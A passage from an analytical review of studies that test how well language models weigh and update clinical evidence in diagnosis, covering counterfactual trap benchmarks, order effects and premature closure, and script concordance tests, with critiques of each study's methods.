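GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest baseline accuracies of the models tested on their own, but their trap rates were above 50%. Chen and colleagues call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness" and conclude that a more capable model learns the usual patterns so well that it has more difficulty overriding them.

The rest of their results give this little support. The table divides each model's correct controls according to what it did with the trap.

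| Model | Controls correct | Kept old diagnosis | Switched correctly | Moved to a third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 43% | 28% | 29% |
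| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Baichuan-M2-32B, a mid-sized medical model, had the highest trap rate. Within the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 235-billion-parameter model. Across all 15 models, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate is about 0.49, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time. The correlation drops to 0.26 without the two models that diagnosed fewer than 15% of the controls correctly.

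A lower trap rate doesn't always mean a better response to the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's trap rate is 9 points below GPT-5's, but the two models switched to the correct diagnosis equally often. When Claude didn't switch correctly, it was more likely than GPT-5 to name a third disease. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table largely because it switched to unrelated diagnoses. The share of correct switches is a better measure of whether a model followed the new finding, and most of the larger models score about the same on it, with Gemini 2.5 Pro lower. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because each model's figures come from the controls it got right, but it gives no reason to think that models generally become easier to trap as they improve.

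All these models have successors now. The table can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do the same.

### Edits that should change nothing

A model can also switch to the correct diagnosis by accident, especially when two diseases are nearly tied, so counterfactual tests need a second edit that should not affect the diagnosis. Suppose changing the patient's job made GPT-5 switch from the original disease to the rival in 10% of the pairs whose control it had diagnosed correctly. Then only about 19 of its 29 points of correct switching could be attributed to the new finding. *MedEinst* has no such edit, so the real figure is unknown.

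Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used both kinds of edit that September to test six mostly small models on 150 MedQA questions. The model itself wrote the edit that should change the answer. The software picked a different answer option as the target, and the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct, then answer the rewritten question. In one success, MedGemma 27B changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

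Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25%) succeeded. In 385 of the 672 failures, the change was realistic but the answer stayed the same. MedGemma 27B answered 87% of the original questions correctly and succeeded in 63% of its attempts. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 82% correctly but succeeded in only 10% of its attempts. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues call this weakness counterfactual fragility, and conclude that accuracy is separate from the ability to find a realistic change that alters the answer.

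The two abilities are probably separate, but the 25% is hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning. The target was the first option that differed from the model's original answer, and sometimes no small change could make it correct. One question described a man with Crohn's disease and asked which biopsy finding was most specific for it. The target was a finding that isn't specific for Crohn's. GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman, which didn't help, but making the target correct would have required changing the disease. Writing an edit is also a different task from responding to one. A student may recognise that a swollen calf suggests an embolism and still struggle to think of a detail that would suggest one.

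For the opposite control, the researchers put a short description of the patient's race and sex before each question, using six combinations, and left the clinical facts that followed unchanged. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20%. But the edit was faulty, because the software always added an age of 45 if it didn't find an age in the expected form at the start of the question. One vignette therefore began with a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". Sex and age can also be medically relevant, so some of the changes may have been reasonable.

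The other problem is that Deb Purkayastha and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary between runs, and they don't subtract the changes that would have occurred without any edit. The 20% therefore mixes the effect of the prefix with random variation. The results still show why the opposite control matters. OpenBioLLM 8B changed its answer on 59% of the questions, apparently counting any question on which at least one prefix had an effect, yet it produced a valid change, as the task required, in only 18% of its own attempts.

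*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (November 2026), a newer experiment with a cleaner edit, tested whether a patient's register, or style of speaking, affects the diagnosis. It compared the differences between styles with the variation that occurs anyway. Gemini 4 Carbon worded its main diagnosis differently for two contrasting styles in 22 of 400 cases, for example by adding "single-vessel disease" to a diagnosis of stable angina. It never named an essentially different disease, so the true rate of such changes is probably below about 0.75%.

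At least one current model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is very stable when the patient's style of speaking changes. A crude template matcher would also ignore style, so this stability alone doesn't show that the model weighs the evidence. To show that, it would also have to change its diagnosis when a deciding finding changes.

### Forcing a check of the evidence

If models overlook the finding that overrules the usual answer, making them look for it should help. Medical teachers do something similar when they ask a student how the diagnosis would change if a key symptom were absent. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this question into a diagnostic system. Several copies of a model act as specialists, edit findings in the case, measure how far confidence in each diagnosis shifts, and discuss the results. Average accuracy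 improved for all seven models tested. Llama-3.1-8B gained 13 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 4 over the next-best method. Models that were already strong tended to gain less. The test used ordinary cases, not counterfactual pairs, so the gains don't show that the models became less likely to give the usual answer when a finding overrules it.

Chen and colleagues did test a remedy on their pairs. Their system, ECR-Agent, takes the model Qwen3-32B through a fixed procedure. The model proposes five diagnoses and separately lists each finding as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical sources for findings that would separate the candidates. Each diagnosis *d* receives a score,

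S(*d*) = *w*ₘ × matches − *w*꜀ × conflicts − *w*ₛ × expected findings that are missing,

where the three *w* terms are fixed weights. A final step considers the scores, the first impression and similar past cases before settling on a diagnosis.

This check lowered the Bias Trap Rate from 43% to 38%. Adding what the system had learned from 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, lowered it to 34%. The second drop overstates the improvement because it came from more answers that named a third disease, not from more correct switches. Among the correct controls, the share of correct switches rose from 29% to 36% with the evidence check, then slipped to 35% with the training cases. The training did raise baseline accuracy from 55% to 69%, although the source's probabilities imply a limit of about half. Either those probabilities are inaccurate or the system learned some conventions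 of the artificial data.

The scoring formula is also odd for a system meant to replace pattern matching, because it still compares findings with a template and applies penalties. Within each category, it counts findings without weighting them, so a match that is twice as common in one disease as in another adds as much as one that is fifty times as common. The final step does prioritize findings that distinguish the candidates, and much of the benefit probably comes from that.

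In the case of the 22-year-old smoker, ECR-Agent reached the listed answer, pulmonary embolism. In its record of the evidence, it wrongly treated the old clot as ruling out a pneumothorax. It also counted the lack of confirming imaging against pneumothorax, although the vignette contains no imaging for an embolism either.

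## Holding on to the first hypothesis

In the counterfactual tests, each model read the whole case before it answered. In practice, findings arrive in stages, starting with the complaint, then the examination, and perhaps days later the biopsy. A model that receives a case this way may end with its first diagnosis because that diagnosis was right or because of a fault. Researchers often use one name for several different faults of this kind.

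### Anchoring, premature closure and order

In the earlier example, the young woman's notes open with last year's kidney stone. A model that reads about her fever, migrating pain and tender abdomen but still answers "kidney stone" is anchoring, because it has the evidence and misjudges it. Giving the same answer before anyone has taken her temperature is premature closure. In that case the model stopped too soon, though it may have correctly judged everything it read.

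Several faults can make a model's diagnosis depend on the order of the findings. Anchoring gives too much weight to whatever comes first. A model may also give too much weight to whatever comes last, a bias Elstein and Schwarz report in clinicians. Premature closure can cause order dependence even in a model that weighs each finding perfectly.

Suppose a kidney stone and appendicitis start out equally likely, and a model answers as soon as one is at least five times as likely as the other. It will receive three findings, with likelihood ratios invented for this example: blood in the urine favours a stone by 6 to 1, migrating pain favours appendicitis by 4 to 1, and fever favours appendicitis by 5 to 1. If the blood comes first, the odds reach 6 to 1 for a stone and the model stops. If the pain comes first and the fever second, the odds reach 4 to 1 and then 20 to 1 for appendicitis, and the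 model stops. All three findings together favour appendicitis by 20 to 6, a probability of about 77%. The model's answer depends on the order of the findings, which should not matter, even though its arithmetic is correct at every step.

A model may hold on to its first hypothesis because it weighs the findings badly or because it stops reading them too soon. An experimenter can separate the two causes by making the model read all the findings before it answers. If their order still changes the diagnosis, the model is weighing them badly. If the difference disappears, the model had stopped reading too soon.

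### When the first finding should count most

Relying on early information is not an error in itself. If the first finding favours a disease by 20 to 1 and the next three have likelihood ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 1.2, the odds end at about 29 to 1. A model that weighed every finding correctly would give the same diagnosis after the first finding as after the fourth, so its diagnoses would be indistinguishable from those of a model that ignored the later findings.

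Emergency triage, the first assessment, in which a nurse decides how urgently each patient needs care, often works this way by design. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, then whether the situation is high-risk. The nurse can usually answer both questions from the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming) and the first vital signs. The rest of the interview mostly helps the nurse predict how many kinds of tests and treatments the patient will need, which separates levels 3, 4 and 5.

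A good triage nurse relies on the chief complaint. To show that a model relies on it too much because it comes first, an experiment has to move the complaint later in the case description without changing its content.

### Six models at the triage desk

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues ran such an experiment in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026). They took 425 emergency records with known urgency levels and used language models to turn each one into a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Six models rated urgency at five checkpoints: after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and after each further quarter of the conversation. The models did not name diseases, so the results bear on diagnosis only indirectly.

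The score was a kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) that penalises an error by the square of its size, so confusing levels 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing neighbouring levels. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the complete written record, between 0.32 and 0.47 with only the first four turns of the simulated conversations, and between 0.33 and 0.46 with the whole conversation. Four models showed no detectable change from the first checkpoint to the last, and the two Qwen-3.5 models got slightly worse. The models' reasoning modes were off in these runs, but switching them on lowered every model's final score.

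Three clinicians did far better than the models on 50 of the simulated conversations, where both could either commit to a rating at each checkpoint or wait for more of the conversation. The clinicians' agreement with the true level was 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, while the best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.295. The clinicians also tended to wait longer, but early commitment can't explain most of the gap, because models that had to read to the end scored at most 0.46 on the full set.

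The clinicians' figures are surprisingly high, given that the three had three months, one year and two years of emergency experience. Srirag and colleagues cite studies that found measurable error rates in nurses' own ratings in US emergency departments, so near-perfect agreement with recorded ratings is hard to achieve even for people who make such ratings every day. Someone should repeat the comparison with other clinicians and real conversations.

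The researchers then edited the simulated conversations by shuffling the turns, deleting the opening that contains the complaint, or moving that opening to the end. The table shows how much each edit changed a model's score after the model had read the whole conversation. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Turns shuffled | Complaint deleted | Complaint moved to the end |
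|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.025 | −0.019 | −0.018 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.009 | −0.022 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.001 | −0.010 | +0.013 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.016 | −0.089* | −0.034 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | −0.016 | −0.040* | −0.020 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | +0.018 | −0.062* | −0.026 |

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. The table supports the narrower claim that the complaint's content mattered more than its position, since moving it to the very end restored baseline performance. Shuffling the turns had no detectable effect either, except at the first checkpoint, where it lowered scores by 0.09 to 0.25. The models had less information at that point because shuffling had often moved the complaint out of the first four turns.

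Half the models didn't even need the opening. The conversations are repetitive, so the models could reconstruct the complaint fairly closely from the later turns alone. A model anchored to its opening information should have performed worse without it than these did.

The stronger result is that deleting up to half of the later turns changed no model's final score by more than about 0.02. Redundancy in those turns is an unlikely explanation, because the clinicians evidently found much more in the same conversations. But the models' ratings also clustered at levels 2 and 3 from the first checkpoint to the last, and a tendency to choose the middle of the scale would keep scores flat even without anchoring on the complaint.

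An anchored model's probabilities would stay roughly constant, but in all four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level fell as the simulated conversation went on. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the geometric mean dropped from about 11% to 5%.

The table shows only changes in overall agreement. Shuffling could have raised ten patients' ratings and lowered ten others' without changing the score, so the results don't establish that any one patient's rating was independent of order.

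### One finding at a time

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested actual diagnoses the same month in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* Their test comes closer to separating how a model weighs evidence from when it stops collecting it. Their benchmark, MedEVM, contains 1,050 cases from published reports, each split into about 26 findings. The model first sees ten candidate diagnoses, then receives one finding per turn. After each finding it must either wait or answer, and an answer ends the case.

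Every case has a marked point at which the evidence first rules out all nine wrong candidates. In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing his hearing in one ear for a year. The ear examination, the hearing test and an exploratory operation leave several explanations open. The ninth finding is a tissue sample full of branching fungal threads, which fits only a fungus ball in the middle ear. Across all cases, the marked point comes at the 21st finding on average.

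The researchers also measured the probability a model gave each of the ten options at every turn before it answered. To do this, they copied the conversation, made the copy begin an answer, and read off the probabilities. They never fed the copy back into the real run.

None of the nine models (from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Kimi families) chose well when to stop. Qwen3-8B answered before the marked point in 99% of cases. Kimi-K2.5 did so in only 16%, but Kimi-K2.5, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gave no answer in 31–37% of cases. Yet in the cases they had not answered by the marked point, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70–86%.

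To test the effect of order, Feng and colleagues shuffled only the findings before the marked point. Between 29% and 53% of outcomes changed, depending on the model, including cases where the model answered in one order but never in the other. But many of these runs ended before the model had seen all the shuffled findings. Where both runs reached the marked point, and so contained the same evidence, outcomes differed in only 4–21% of cases.

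The beliefs at that point were also close on average, though some cases may have differed a good deal. The researchers compared them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The averages were between 0.009 and 0.044. If one run gives the leading diagnosis 80% and another gives it 60%, with the remainder on one other diagnosis, the divergence is 0.024.

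Even the remaining 4–21% may have little to do with order. Merely reassigning the letters A to J among the ten candidates changed 10–29% of outcomes. These models are unstable under edits that carry no information, and any estimate of an order effect includes some of that instability. Shuffling the findings still changed more outcomes than relettering did in every model, with a minimum of 29.0% for shuffling and a maximum of 28.8% for relettering.

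### What waiting repaired

In the most direct test of stopping, the researchers reran every case that a model had answered early and blocked any answer before the marked point. From that point on, the model could answer or wait as before. The table shows the results for six of the nine models.

| Model | Cases answered early | Accuracy of the early answers | Accuracy after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
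| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 522 | 33% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 178 | 46% | 77% |

Accuracy on these cases rose by 30–48 points across all nine models. Over the whole benchmark, the gain ranged from 5 points for the two Kimi models to 45 for Qwen3-8B, depending on how often the model had been hasty.

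Together with the shuffling results, this suggests that the models go wrong more by stopping too early than by weighing the evidence badly. They usually recognised the right diagnosis once they had the evidence for it. In most cases where a model's diagnosis changed with the order of the evidence, at least one run had ended before the evidence was complete, as in the kidney stone example.

The experiment is weaker evidence about anchoring, because the software left each blocked early answer out of the conversation. The model therefore never had to abandon a diagnosis it had already given, as a doctor who has written "kidney stone" in the chart might. Some of the gain also comes from the design, because the finding at the marked point is by definition the one that settles the case. A model could improve at that point by recognising a fungus under the microscope and still be poor at weighing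 a dozen weaker clues.

### Findings that mislead

Another part of the study does show faulty weighing. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted a realistic finding that favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Each finding had a weak and a strong version. For the man with the fungus ball, one inserted finding was a pressure test result suggesting fluid behind the eardrum.

When the insertion came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1 to 27 points compared with the weak one. The largest loss was for Qwen3.6-27B, at 26.7 points, and much of it again seems to come from stopping. The strong version made this model submit the wrong diagnosis 35 points more often. But when the researchers showed it the complete case and only read its probabilities, the strong version added just 9 points to the wrong diagnosis. The misleading finding did most of its damage by prompting an answer before the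 correction arrived. (Qwen3-8B lost only 1 point, probably because it had so little accuracy to lose.)

The 9-point difference is still too large. A stronger clue should make the wrong diagnosis more probable at first, but a decisive finding should then remove almost all of the difference. Suppose the stronger clue makes the wrong diagnosis three times as likely as the right one, the weaker clue makes them equally likely, and the decisive finding favours the right one by 1,000 to 1. The probability of the wrong diagnosis should then end at about 0.3% with the stronger clue and 0.1% with the weaker one, a difference of about 0.2 points. Across the nine models, the actual difference was between 4 and 13 points.

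Misleading findings also misled the models when added after the marked point. One woman's X-ray showed dye passing from her womb into her bowel, which only an abnormal channel between a fallopian tube and the bowel could explain. The researchers then added an inflamed cervix, which can coexist with the channel but does not explain the dye. Late insertions like this one made the models rank the correct diagnosis first less often, by 4 to 18 points, again comparing strong insertions with weak ones. The immediate effect on belief was larger for late insertions (a median of 26 points) than for early ones (20 points). This is, if anything, the reverse of anchoring, although the evidence already presented also differed.

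### How far to trust the marked point

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 each chose the marked point independently, and a case was kept only if all three agreed exactly and a fourth model confirmed their choice. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds then checked 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurately annotated. Requiring unanimity probably favours cases with one decisive finding, such as a biopsy, over cases in which the evidence builds gradually. An error of a turn or two in the marked point matters less, since counting answers within two turns of it as timely lowers Qwen3-235B's rate of early answers from 50% to 34%, and Qwen3-8B's only from 99% to 96%.

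Answering before the mark is not necessarily a mistake. The mark requires that nine rival diagnoses be impossible, and doctors commit to working diagnoses on much less evidence, though they can change their minds the next day, whereas an answer in MedEVM was final. An answer given at 90% confidence would count as premature but would usually be right. However, fewer than half of these models' early answers were correct, so their early answering can't be justified this way.

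The instructions may have encouraged haste, since they told the model to answer as soon as the evidence singled out one candidate and described the exercise as "not a real clinical workup". Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 17% of cases in the main experiment but 50% in a later comparison on the same benchmark, so small differences in the set-up clearly mattered.

With reasoning switched on, the seven models in Feng and colleagues' study answered early in 94–99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's early-answer rate rose from 25% to 97%, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 71% to 29%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning can reinforce premature answers. It may, but the format magnifies any such tendency, because a model has about 20 chances to answer before the marked point and can't take an answer back. A model with a 16% chance of answering at each turn will answer early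 in 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%, of cases.

Some of the scores also look too low for ordinary overconfidence to explain. With ten candidates, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and three of the Qwen3 models scored 11–14% with reasoning on. They must often have answered with almost no information about the patient. A model would do this if it treated each turn as a question requiring its best guess, so the result may reflect how these models interpret the task more than how they would handle a patient.

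### Making the model show its evidence

Feng and colleagues also built a remedy, a program called EVD-Harness that takes the decision to stop partly out of the model's hands. It works in four steps:

1. The program looks up the candidates in a reference collection, compiled from other case reports, of findings that separate easily confused diseases.
2. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. If it proposes one, a separate call to the same model reviews the proposal. The reviewer must say which findings favour it over its rivals and what is still missing, and must quote the patient's record.
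4. Software checks that the quotations really appear in the record. The diagnosis goes through only if they do and the reviewer accepts it. Otherwise the program waits for the next finding.

With the harness, accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points for all five models tested. Shuffling the findings changed 1–5% of outcomes, compared with 29–45% without the harness.

The 51-point gain was for Claude Opus 4.8, which went from 34% to 85%, and most of it came from changes unrelated to checking evidence. On its own, the model rarely answered early, and in 60% of cases it never answered. On a sample of 200 cases, showing it fewer of its past actions and changing how the program handled its responses raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 75%, without the reference collection or the reviewer. The full harness added another 11.5 points. For the other four models, the same handling changes slightly lowered accuracy,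 so their gains came from the reference collection and the review. The collection mattered more, since removing it lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 9 for removing the reviewer.

In a further test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which present the whole case at once, all five models did better without the reviewer. This fits the idea that the reviewer mainly helps models decide when to stop waiting for evidence. When no more evidence is coming, a reviewer that can only accept a diagnosis or ask to wait is of little use and will sometimes block a correct answer.

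### When psychiatrists mark the point

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 real notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English and divided into up to five sections, from presenting symptoms to other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists independently marked the first section at which a diagnosis was justified, or judged that the note never justified one. This avoids the circularity of having language models decide when language models should stop. When both psychiatrists thought a note sufficient, they agreed on the section 94% of the time.

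The nine models could diagnose, ask for more information or decline. When the prompt simply asked for a diagnosis, the great majority of their diagnoses came too early. After the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 in just over half. The psychiatrists had read each full note before marking the section where there was enough information to diagnose, and when they disagreed, the researchers used the earlier section. Both choices would tend to place the mark too early, so the true rate of premature diagnosis may be higher.

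This is premature closure in the proper sense because the evidence here was incomplete, unlike in the behaviour that Handler and colleagues gave that name. Early diagnoses were also less accurate than timely ones. That comparison is weaker than the one in MedEVM because it compares different cases instead of running the same case twice, and the cases that lead to early diagnoses may be harder.

Telling the models that they could ask or decline made them wait, but it also made them miss diagnoses they should have given. Given the full note and permission to decline, most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists had judged insufficient. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious but declined nearly 60% of the sufficient cases. The instruction seems to have changed the models' general willingness to answer more than their ability to tell when they should. The estimates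 for insufficient cases are rough because only about one note in ten was insufficient.

### When the model chooses what to look for

In MedEVM and Safe-Psych, a model that waits receives every finding in turn, but a doctor has to ask for findings, so a first hypothesis can do harm by steering the doctor's questions.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested this with OncoRounds, a set of 20 blood-cancer cases that a specialist wrote from scratch, so the models couldn't have remembered them. Thirty-two models requested information one item at a time over three rounds and gave a diagnosis after each. They obtained about 57% of the available items in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which held the genetic results that treatment often depends on. Models that obtained more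 information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), but this may be because more capable models do better at both.

Braitsch and colleagues report "pronounced diagnostic anchoring" because 212 of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the last round. But the answer key became stricter with each round. In one case, models correctly began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and correctly moved to acute myeloid leukaemia when the evidence changed. Their last-round answers still counted as failures because they omitted the exact genetic subtype and risk group, even though changing the diagnosis was the opposite of anchoring.

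Of the 307 diagnoses that were right at first, 156 (50.8%) were not fully correct in the last round, compared with 66% of those that were wrong at first. Anchoring could account for at most this 15-point difference, and some of the difference must arise because hard cases are hard in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the models' written reasoning for errors such as anchoring and premature closure, and found any error in only 8.8% of the responses.

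*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the opening better. In this study, a model interviews a simulated patient who may have several diseases at once. In one experiment, each patient had two equally severe diseases, and the model interviewed the same patient twice, once with an opening from each disease. Without this swap, the model might find the disease in the opening more often just because it was easier to recognise. GPT-5.6 found the disease in the opening about twice as often as the other.

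What comes first clearly affects the result, but the cause need not be faulty weighing of evidence. The model is given the first disease's symptoms but has to ask for the second's. Even a model that weighed evidence perfectly would find the first disease more often if it never asked about the second's symptoms. A related experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51% of consultations when the opening included two symptoms that the diseases shared, compared with 37% when it included two that belonged to the first alone.

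When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions, it had an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two diseases, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. Stopping too early was therefore not the whole problem. GPT-5.6 also did poorly when it didn't have to ask questions. Given the complete record of a patient with two diseases, it named exactly the right pair in 10% of cases, compared with 6% when it had to conduct the interview.

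Kesmen and colleagues suggest that the model treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that evidence for one counts against the others. This is correct for an exam question with a single right answer, but it fails for a patient with two diseases, because a model whose probabilities must add up to 100% can't assign 90% to both.

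## Revising a diagnosis by the right amount

A model can revise its diagnosis in the right direction and still be badly wrong about how much a finding matters. The earlier patient with fever, cough and sharp chest pain had a 20% probability of pulmonary embolism and an 80% probability of pneumonia. The patient's swollen calf, with a likelihood ratio of 10, raised the probability of embolism to 71%. A finding with a ratio of 2 would have raised it to only 33%, and one with a ratio of 100 to 96%. A doctor might order another test at 33% and start treatment at 96%. A model that treated all three findings as near-proof of embolism would revise in the right direction each time but would wrongly treat many pneumonia patients for embolism.

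Text that adds no diagnostic information should not change the diagnosis. Feng and colleagues, who showed that misleading clinical findings shifted models' beliefs too far, also inserted text of this kind, either a repeated finding or an irrelevant passage. The model's next response differed between these two versions in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons.

### A test from medical schools

Medical teachers use the script concordance test to measure this skill in people. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the format. Each question follows a short vignette and has three parts: a hypothesis ("if you were thinking of"), a new finding ("and then you were to find"), and a five-point scale from −2 to +2 for the finding's effect on the hypothesis. A rating of 0 means that the finding makes no difference, not "I don't know".

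The questions deliberately have no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors, ideally at least 15 for an important exam, rates them independently, and each rating then earns

credit = panel members who chose this rating / panel members who chose the most popular rating.

Suppose the vignette describes the young woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, the hypothesis is appendicitis, and the new finding is a normal white cell count. Fifteen hypothetical panel members vote as follows.

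| Rating | Meaning | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Ruled out or almost ruled out | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Less likely | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0 | Neither more nor less likely | 5 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| +1 | More likely | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| +2 | Certain or almost certain | 0 | 0 |

The test score is the average credit as a percentage. It differs from accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. On questions like this one, another expert whose opinions followed the same spread would average only (9 × 1 + 5 × 0.56 + 1 × 0.11)/15, or about 79%, and random ratings would average 33%.

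### Ten models and 750 questions

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave the test to language models in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a February 2025 preprint. They assembled 750 questions from 10 datasets and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. Nine of the datasets had never been released, so their panels' ratings are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%.

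The version in *NEJM AI* later that year covered ten models, all now superseded. According to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMed Project's summary of the paper, o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Among the others, o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not do as well as senior residents or attending physicians.

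McCoy and colleagues also report "striking overconfidence" in the models' ratings, too many of which were at the ends of the scale. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes the paper as saying that models trained to reason at length "underused the 0 response". PcMed Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible under uncertainty. That can't be a general rule, since o3 is such a model and ranked first.

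The models' difficulty with giving a rating of 0 could account for much of their shortfall. In an interview for The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy said that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant finding and that the models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time. If a wrong non-zero rating earned 0.4 on average instead of 1, these errors would lower the total score by 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.6, or about 16 points.

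The models' 90% should be compared with a human figure, however. If "irrelevant" means that 0 was the panel's most common rating, some of the experts chose another one. On a question where 8 of 15 chose 0, 47% of the panel thought the finding mattered. The models' 90% would still be much too high. Training on licensing questions may be part of the reason. These questions contain few irrelevant details, so a model that learned from them could reasonably treat a new finding as relevant.

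### Losing marks without misjudging the evidence

A model can also lose marks by reading the scale differently from the panel. In the table above, +1 describes a change in probability ("more likely"), but +2 describes the resulting probability ("certain or almost certain"). A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises one hypothesis from 20% to 71%, which is a +1, and another from 80% to 98%, which is arguably a +2. Other versions of the test label the top of the scale "much more likely", which makes +2 a fair answer in both cases.

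Doctors tend to avoid the ends of the scale. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) found that −2 and +2 together made up between 18% and 32% of panel members' answers on three exams. Suppose nine panel members choose +1, three choose +2 and three choose 0. A model that judges the direction correctly but answers +2 gets a third of a mark, the same as it would get for calling the finding irrelevant (0).

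Merging the ratings into three (less likely, unchanged, more likely) would remove this penalty. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale because experts themselves misunderstand the five-point one. But a three-point scale can't test whether someone can tell a strong finding from a weak one, which is much of the reason for using the test.

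Merging also doesn't solve the problem with 0, the answer that a finding has no effect. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, points out that it is very hard to prove that a finding has no effect on a hypothesis, if only because it may bear on a rival diagnosis and the probabilities have to add up to 1. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 moves a 20% probability to 21.6%. An expert would call that 0 and a model that takes the scale literally would call it +1, even though they agree about the evidence.

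Scores in the fifties are hard to interpret for another reason. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that answering 0 to every question would score 52–53% on all three exams, which beat the average medical student on one of them. A person could apparently get about the same score as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 52.1% without weighing any evidence, although Gemini's score came from different questions and the models erred in the opposite direction.

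Custers mainly objects that the test counts the most popular expert opinion as correct, though the experts never have to defend it. If doctors revise their probabilities less than Bayes' rule implies, as Elstein and Schwarz reported, then a model that followed the rule exactly would look overconfident next to a panel of doctors. The test alone can't distinguish that model from one that really does revise too much.

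### The same format with real emergency notes

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) turned 194 real emergency cases into 787 rating questions, with the evidence presented in order. It measures agreement with physicians using a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of one step counts a quarter as much as confusing −2 with +2. The 2026 version has results for somewhat newer models.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.677, and 0.676 with its thinking mode on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662, and 0.652 with thinking. The older o4-mini scored slightly higher than all of them, at 0.691. Extended reasoning evidently didn't help either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 here, and it lowered their scores by at most 0.01.

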